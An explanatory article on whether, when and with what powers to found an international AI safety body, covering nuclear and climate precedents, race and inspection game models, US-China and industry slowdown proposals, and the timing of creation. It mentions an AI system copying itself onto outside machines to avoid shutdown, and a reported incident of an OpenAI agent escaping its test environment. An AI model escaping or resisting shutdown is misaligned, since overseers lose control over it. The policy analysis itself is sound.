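# When to create an international AI safety body, and how to make it effective

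## What an international AI safety body would be

An international AI safety body is an organisation of several states whose ongoing task is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It may advise governments, set standards, carry out inspections or enforce rules. No worldwide body can yet inspect an AI developer or order one to stop. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, since it can fine companies, but its authority covers only models on the European market. Most other public bodies in the field assess evidence, test models or host meetings.

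An international AI safety body would focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Training a frontier system takes a great deal of compute (computing work, measured in arithmetic operations), and few companies can afford enough to stay at the frontier. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, remarked that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. This makes it hard to specify in advance which systems a body should watch.

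### The harms at issue

Someone with little training in chemistry could misuse a model to get working steps for making a nerve agent. Misuse also includes cyberattacks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that AI-enabled attacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations.

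Loss of control means that people can no longer steer, constrain or stop an AI system. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself onto outside machines before engineers can shut it down. Experts disagreed from the start about how seriously to take this risk. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that the fear was drawing attention away from harms already under way. They wrote in June 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. Six months later, the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, written by experts Guterres had appointed, treated loss of control as a possibility nobody could rule out.

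Some AI failures can happen without criminal misuse or a model escaping human control. Suppose banks in thirty countries build their payment checks on one company's model, and a faulty update blocks legitimate transfers in all of them on the same afternoon. Twenty-nine of those countries' governments would have no direct authority over the developer.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks slightly differently. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" harms that come from widespread use, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The systemic group includes disruption to jobs, which proposals for a safety body mostly leave to other institutions.

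### The usual comparisons

Most proposals borrow from one or more of four existing organisations.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research and tells governments what scientists know, without prescribing policy.
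- CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools its members' money, equipment and scientists for joint research.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety and security standards for air travel, and states can close their airspace to flights from places that fall short.

None of them fits AI closely. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, explains why. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across industry and states. Regulators can tell a civilian airliner from a military jet, but they can't class a general-purpose model as civilian or military in the same way. CERN runs experiments in fundamental physics, and the advisory body thought AI research needed a more distributed arrangement.

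The IPCC has the advantage of summarising a mature science. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin in 2023. Afina and Lewis stressed that AI differs physically from nuclear weapons, because inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium and enriched uranium, while software leaves no such traces.

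Afina and Lewis concluded that the nuclear model would not work. Hatz (2025) came to a milder view in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. In her view, the comparison is of some use to researchers even where it doesn't hold, because it gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of failures to avoid, and a precedent for taking ambitious plans seriously. That seems right, but seeing how a power works in the nuclear case doesn't show that states would grant the same power over AI.

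### The ladder of powers

Proposals differ most in how much authority they would give the body. They can be roughly ordered from least to most authority, with states giving up more freedom of action at each step. The Advisory Body's 2023 interim report similarly ordered its list of functions by institutional "hardness" and gave a possible timeframe for each.

| Power | What the body does | Nearest precedent | Time to set up, per the UN AI Advisory Body |
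|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Reviews evidence and reports on risks | IPCC | 6–12 months |
| Set standards | Writes common rules for testing and securing models | ICAO | 12–24 months |
| Inspect | Checks whether developers and states keep the rules | IAEA | 36 months |
| License or restrict | Decides who may train or release the most capable systems | Atomic Development Authority, a failed post-war plan | No separate estimate |
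| Enforce | Imposes a cost on those who break the rules | Security Council action on IAEA findings | 36 months |

Inspections vary in how intrusive they are, and it is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive ones. Ho and colleagues describe the least intrusive form, in which states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and audits whether countries have adopted its standards and apply them. For AI, the most intrusive form would involve detecting and inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of IAEA safeguards.

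A licensing power would normally apply above a threshold. The simplest is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer needs permission. The nuclear precedent suggests that states could struggle to agree on such a power. Hatz discusses plans from the late 1940s under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the formal version, the Baruch Plan, and one study in her review attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance.

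International bodies usually enforce rules by identifying breaches and leaving others to impose consequences. ICAO relies on states to restrict access to their markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty, relies on damage to a country's reputation. The IAEA relies on the threat of Security Council action. Under enforcement, the UN advisers listed still softer measures, such as information sharing, dispute resolution and liability schemes.

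Their timetable also looks tight. They allowed 24 to 36 months to negotiate norms, including any treaty, and 36 months to have verification in place. If the norms have to be agreed first, that leaves at most a year to build the verification system.

### The four models of Ho and colleagues

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (Ho et al., July 2023) is the most cited survey of the options. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, so some were employed by companies that such a body would oversee. The paper lists eight functions that international institutions could perform: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, distributing access to it, setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. It then groups these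 functions into four model institutions, any of which could be new or an extension of an existing one.

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would build consensus by convening experts to write assessments for governments, much as the IPCC does. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" called the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted it would be carried out well, because the science was immature and member states might bend the findings to their interests. The paper suggested that a smaller panel with less political authority might keep up with the technology better.

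An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would handle all the rule-making. It would set standards, help implement them, possibly monitor compliance, and in the longer run control inputs to AI. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force. The paper warns that international standards take a long time to write and that states need a reason to join. To encourage them, it proposes inducements such as access to AI technology or computing resources for members, and import restrictions on AI from countries the organization has not certified. It also suggests that a small club of like-minded states would decide faster but may find other countries harder to enlist later.

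A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. It would be modelled on Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries. Its central dilemma is that a system useful enough to share widely may also be dangerous to share that way.

An **AI Safety Project**, modeled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, would research how to make advanced AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It would need computing power and access to AI companies' models, but the companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold that access. It might also draw safety researchers away from the labs building frontier systems.

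Of the four models, only the Commission and the Governance Organization are plainly safety bodies in the sense used here. The Safety Project would be one if several states ran it. The Collaborative mainly spreads benefits, though access to its technology could be the reward for accepting inspection. The Commission stays on the bottom rung of the ladder, while the Governance Organization could climb most of the way. None of the eight functions includes punishment. States would impose the import restrictions, so even the strongest model depends on its members for enforcement.

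### How the proposal arose

Calls for an intergovernmental panel on AI go back to at least 2018. The stronger proposal, for an agency with the power to inspect, entered mainstream politics in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April two AI experts, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, argued for an international agency in *The Economist*. On 22 May three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than people at most things. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that the company had already made the same proposal at a US Senate hearing.

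The post proposed that the agency inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers could deploy their systems, and set how securely they must guard them. The agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or resources, which tracking compute and energy use would help to identify. It would leave national governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The threshold was convenient for OpenAI because the post described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the scheme would have put no new burden on the products OpenAI was then selling.

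Three weeks later, on 12 June, Guterres told reporters that he would look favourably on a UN agency for AI. He offered as a model the IAEA, which has expert knowledge and some regulatory powers (Lederer, 2023, *UN chief wants to tackle the ‘monster’ of digital disinformation*). He also said that only member states, not the UN secretariat, could create such a body (Taipei Times, 2023).

By the time Guterres addressed the Security Council on 18 July, he had added ICAO and the IPCC to his list of model institutions, which then covered nearly the whole ladder. He gave three reasons why governing AI would be hard: powerful AI models were already in public hands, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

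The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023, did not choose a model in its interim report. In September 2024 it declined to recommend an agency for the time being, saying that nobody had yet made the case for one with verification and enforcement powers and that member states showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. It instead proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small UN office.

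The members listed developments that might change their minds, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI, signs of superintelligence, and systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state. But they warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice unless the early signs are clear and an agency can start work quickly.

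The UN has since set up the panel and the dialogue, and several governments have founded AI safety institutes, which are national offices that test advanced systems. Calls for something stronger returned in 2026.

### Whether, when and with what powers

People who argue about "an IAEA for AI" are often answering different questions: whether the world needs an international body at all, when to found it, and what powers it should have.

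In 2023 and 2024, people who could all be described as supporters of international oversight held such different positions that they would have disagreed on almost any concrete proposal. Afina and Lewis favoured an agency that would gather evidence and assist negotiations, and saw a UN summit in 2025 as a chance to agree on the way forward. OpenAI's leaders wanted a body with the power to inspect and restrict, but only eventually and only above a threshold. The UN advisers accepted that monitoring and enforcement might become necessary but advised against creating an agency for now.

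The body's powers also affect when to create it. The UN advisers estimate that a panel that assesses evidence could be at work within a year. An inspectorate needs trained staff, access to sites and, in most designs, a treaty, so governments have to start well before the year they want it ready.

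## The argument that national rules will not be enough

Supporters of an international body argue that the world would still face a serious risk even if every national government regulated its own AI companies competently. They give four reasons: harm from advanced AI crosses borders, the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone else, restraint puts whoever shows it at a disadvantage, and no state can confirm alone that a rival is holding back.

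The point about borders is the easiest to support. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also worries that one government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate before discovering the mistake.

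The claim about the least careful developer holds only for some risks, and only when that developer is near the frontier. A faulty payment model mostly hurts the banks that use it, however careful other developers are. For weapons help or loss of control, one bad system may be enough to cause the harm. If four companies' models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and a fifth company's model complies, someone planning an attack can use the fifth. A careless developer with a weak model adds little danger.

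Anthropic, a leading AI company, is an example of how competition discourages restraint. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to delay potentially dangerous research on its own when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

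States may feel the same pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security even if its systems become safer. That definition leaves out any benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the catastrophe but has it harm leader and follower alike, so it does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second. This reasoning works only if each side assumes that somebody will build the system anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials who believed this might accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind looked worse.

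Governments have had trouble tracking AI development at home, let alone in a rival country. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of new frontier models only when a developer announced one or chose to notify them. A satellite can find a large data centre in another country, but it can't show what its chips are computing.

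### The race model

The best-known formal version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

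If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team picks the same *s* and wins with probability *1/n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*, so its expected gain is *εse/µ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε/n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s = µ/(en)*, where the chance of disaster is *1 − µ/(en)*. That chance falls to zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

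The table uses the model's formulas with *µ* = 1, which means that a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
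| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

At all these settings, danger rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity between them decreases. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, when *µ* is large and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. More recent work is consistent with the main result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

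Oddly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know every team's capability, the leader sets its safety level *s* to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e*, so it cuts more corners when its rival is close behind. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses *s* = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

This result seems to count against inspections, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment, and each sees what the other does. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond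 to each other. The two results are consistent if information helps rivals who have an agreed limit to defend but hurts rivals who are simply racing. An inspectorate that told states who was ahead, with no agreed limit in place, might make things worse.

### A game between two states

Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to a race can still end up racing. In each cell, the first number is government A's payoff and the second is government B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

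| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

Now suppose the two sign an agreement. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and a cheat who is caught loses *F*. If one side complies, the other gets *5 − pF* on average from cheating and 3 from complying, so complying is better when *pF* exceeds 2. If *F* is 4, *p* must exceed one half. If *F* is 2 or less, complying is no better than cheating, even when detection is certain.

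It isn't obvious where a penalty of 4 would come from. With no authority above the two states, the natural response to cheating is to resume the race. That cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2, a loss of 3, so *p* has to exceed two-thirds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of a possible US-China pause, analyses a fuller version of this game. The penalty for cheating is again a return to the race, but inspectors need to catch only about 32% of cheats. That threshold differs from two-thirds entirely because Gan uses different payoffs: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1 for a race. Gan writes that no evidence guides the national values behind those payoffs, so neither threshold is an estimate of what a real inspectorate would need. At 32%, the agreement holds because cheating is no longer worth trying, but a government that tried anyway would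 still succeed about 68% of the time.

The simple game leaves out the cost of inspection and the passage of time. Each state gains 1 by moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither would accept inspections that cost it more than 1. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the faster it catches up with the frozen frontier. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries would willingly keep the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day.

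Other omissions are harder to quantify, including that inspectors could accuse an innocent state, governments could change, and a third country could join the race. Even a workable agreement doesn't guarantee cooperation, because in Gan's game mutual racing remains a stable outcome alongside mutual restraint.

These payoffs are open to dispute. If racing alone carries a high enough risk of catastrophe, the lone racer's payoff might be 2.5 rather than 5. A would then do best to hold back whenever it expected B to do the same, and the two would need reassurance more than punishment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how badly states rate a loss of control, how far apart they are in the race and how much the winner gains. Both may pause out of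 self-interest, both may race, each may pause only if it trusts the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but the conditional result doesn't depend on sharing that aim.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with firms. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. So the argument for outside enforcement is strongest where leaders see enough danger to want an agreement but not enough to hold back on their own.

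### Strong law in a few countries

The world may not need much diplomacy, because so few governments host companies that matter. Belfield counted five to ten firms that frontier regulation should target. The chip supply chain is also narrow, with only one to three companies at many steps, whereas each sensitive good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield's domestic regime would require a developer to notify its government before a large training run and submit a risk assessment. The developer would also have to protect its models from theft, accept audits of its data centres and eventually obtain permission to release a risky system. Companies that refused could lose access to the advanced chips they need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed part of such a regime in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous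 AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

A host government can also act fast. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to that model and to the more capable Claude Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from the public, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. But the US government acted on its own view of national security, and foreign users had no say in the restriction or its later removal.

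Gan's simulation suggests that national restraint can reduce risk more than the four-step argument implies. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts, with one country six months behind the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. After those 12 months, however, the follower overtakes the leader, whereas a joint pause can continue, reducing the risk to 7% at 24 months.

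These figures come from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and they assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level. If the second country's programme remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%. Some domestic rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, made the leader safer in the simulation but raised the global risk, because they slowed the leader late in the race, when the follower could catch up.

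AI models also spread beyond the reach of any one country's laws. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can download and modify open-source models without the developer's knowledge, and that nearly all Chinese models are open-source. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the best American models. Belfield sees national law as a foundation and wants an international agency to monitor it, so that each government can be sure others aren't hosting secret training runs. He warns that this scheme would be much less appealing if better algorithms or distributed training let developers build frontier models without huge data centres.

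### A deal between Washington and Beijing

If the main problem is a race between two countries, those two could settle it themselves. Gan notes that cooperation between rivals is easier when they are few and share a large stake, and a US-China pause would meet both conditions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the US and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The proposal makes verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

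Many specialists would accept far less. After the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, MacCarthy and Schonander urged both governments to exchange testing methods and safety practices without bargaining over limits. Each government would adopt precautions because it found them useful at home. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, also favours starting small, with steps such as emergency contacts between agencies, and blames the slow progress more on politics than on technical difficulty.

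Such an exchange could help where safety serves a country's own interest, for example when a country wants to stop criminals from using its models to attack a power grid. It would do little about the race in the two-state game, where the problem is the temptation to cheat. A binding deal would address that temptation, but it could leave out developers and data centres in third countries. The United States and China could press other states to join, but those states might object to limits they had no part in setting.

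### Agreement among the companies

Companies know more than governments about what they are building, and they could slow down without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree, so Amodei thought the US government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver.

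Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies conspired to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their case relies on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

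Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself and object only to collective restraint. They don't argue that safety is a pretext. They also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Under their position, companies could still slow down alone, which competition discourages, or ask for public rules that President Donald Trump had already rejected.

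An antitrust exemption for AI companies has little support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration similarly suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators could help. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

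The companies may have more legal room than the dispute suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes for joint safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-seeking firms can restrain one another without government when the danger is high enough, because a disaster would end everyone's profits. But the model has only two firms, and they restrain each other less when capabilities are hidden. A real pact would also have to hold back companies that never joined it, including Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and even a complete legal victory wouldn't give the American companies a way to inspect those.

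### Whether the danger is too speculative

All of this may be premature. In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation think tank, argues that the risk from superintelligent AI, like the risk from hostile aliens, is potentially catastrophic but hypothetical and unprovable. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" would unfairly equate AI with nuclear weapons and invite heavy restrictions. Like Ho and colleagues, he doubts that the science is mature enough for an expert panel. He thinks both proposals try to manage a technology before anyone knows whether it is possible. He recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

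Castro too sees a use for an institution, but his alternative would have no power over developers. It is a research institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence, collect reports from researchers and whistleblowers, and plan what to do if somebody found it. He thinks the shared research could help the United States and China despite their rivalry.

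Castro was responding to calls for a six-month pause on AI research, and part of his case is weaker now. In 2026 Mythos found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release publicly. A state can suffer a cyberattack that uses such flaws whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. His objection still applies to the 15% and 75% in the formal models, which are inputs that nobody has measured. His view that the danger is remote is also a problem for treaty advocates, because if leaders share it, Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case applies and restraint is unlikely to last.

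### A body or only an agreement

If the argument survives all these objections, it shows that rival states need a common limit, a way to detect breaches and a penalty for them. An agreement can supply all three. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons by treaty and checked each other's compliance without an international agency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an AI agreement is more stable the less a defector gains and the more safety it gives up by restarting the race. Neither factor depends directly on whether the inspectors work for an international body or for the states themselves.

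The case for a standing organisation is more practical. Two states need only one arrangement to check each other, but ten states that all check one another need 45. States may also hesitate to let a rival's officials into their most valuable data centres. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors who work for neither side could examine sensitive records and report only whether a state had kept the rules, though states would still have to trust the inspectors.

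Limits on AI also go out of date. Belfield expects compute thresholds to rise over time, and in Gan's model the time allowed for detecting a breach has to shrink as computing power grows. Two governments on good terms could renegotiate such details every year, but with many members, or during a diplomatic crisis, permanent staff with authority to revise them would help. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified safety regimes strengthens the case for an international body, because the countries that want the chips are unlikely to accept a competitor's judgment on whether they qualify.

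## Arguments for acting early, at a trigger, or after a crisis

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s. Its members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads, so an international agency founded on their advice would have focused on dust.

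AI policy already shows signs of both difficulties. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) describes the "pacing problem", in which companies build new AI faster than governments can write rules for it. But early rules can also be badly wrong. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that treaty proposals set compute thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest would have covered GPT-3, a model from 2020.

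Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and choosing arrangements that make them quick to detect and easy to correct. This favours a body that can revise its own rules, and counts against writing a number into a treaty that members can change only by consensus.

### The value of waiting

A government gains by waiting when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming. Economists call this gain option value. For an AI safety body, the size of the gain depends mostly on whether the information would arrive in time.

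Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless an international body prevents it. Founding the body costs 10 and the catastrophe costs 1,000. Governments that found it now pay 10 whatever happens. Governments that wait pay nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, they pay 10 if they get a warning in time, which has probability *r*, and lose 1,000 otherwise. Waiting therefore costs 0.2 × [10*r* + 1,000(1 − *r*)] on average, which is less than 10 only if *r* is above about 96%.

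That calculation assumes a body founded today would work. If there is a 30% chance that its founders prepare for the wrong danger, waiting looks better. The table gives the value of *r* above which waiting is the better choice. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a body founded after a timely warning always works.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Early body always works | Early body works 70% of the time |
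|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 66% |

A warning is timely only if the body can start work before the harm occurs. The UN's advisers allowed 36 months to set up inspections, so governments starting from nothing would need three years' notice. With trained staff and a draft treaty, they might need only six months, and many more warnings would be timely. People who disagree about timing often disagree about how likely a timely warning is and how much governments can prepare to use one.

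### Founding an agency now

Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments "will already have failed" if they wait for the first AI crisis before building serious institutions. They published the article on 6 July 2026, as governments met in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both had taken part in the UN advisory body that declined to recommend an agency in 2024. They now think the risks are no longer speculative, and cite AI agents, new cyber capabilities and security flaws in systems around the world.

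Their proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would help governments learn to regulate AI and give them a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It could build on the methods that national AI institutes already develop together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

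Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, such as the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't think the founders should wait for them to join. They also think public worry about AI could help build institutions, but may fade if nobody uses it.

This plan does well by Collingridge's standard because its members could correct a small agency that mostly measures and advises. But the agency would have little influence over the most important developers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) points out that these companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and that middle powers no longer want strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. The agency's likely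 founders therefore have the most reason to avoid antagonizing their technology suppliers. The agency might still improve the odds of a timely warning if companies agreed to report incidents to it.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

States may also agree to fairer deals while it is still unclear which of them will end up ahead. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning 100 from AI while the other gets nothing. Agreeing to share equally guarantees each state 50, which equals its average without a deal, so a cautious state would sign. Once one state expects a 90% chance of winning, the same agreement gives it 40 less than its average without a deal, and it will probably refuse.

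In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) suggest that states and companies are more likely to accept and honour commitments to share the economic gains from AI if they make them before those gains arrive. Their example is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output.

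The argument has weakened as the leaders have become obvious. Most governments already know that their countries won't overtake the United States or China. Those two can't be sure which of them will win, but Roussel and colleagues found in their model that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. Uncertainty about the size of the gains is more useful, because signatories who promise to share an enormous windfall pay nothing until they have one.

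### Prohibiting superintelligence now

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to start by banning superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

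A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, outlines a way to begin without a worldwide treaty, in which the United Kingdom would first prohibit superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

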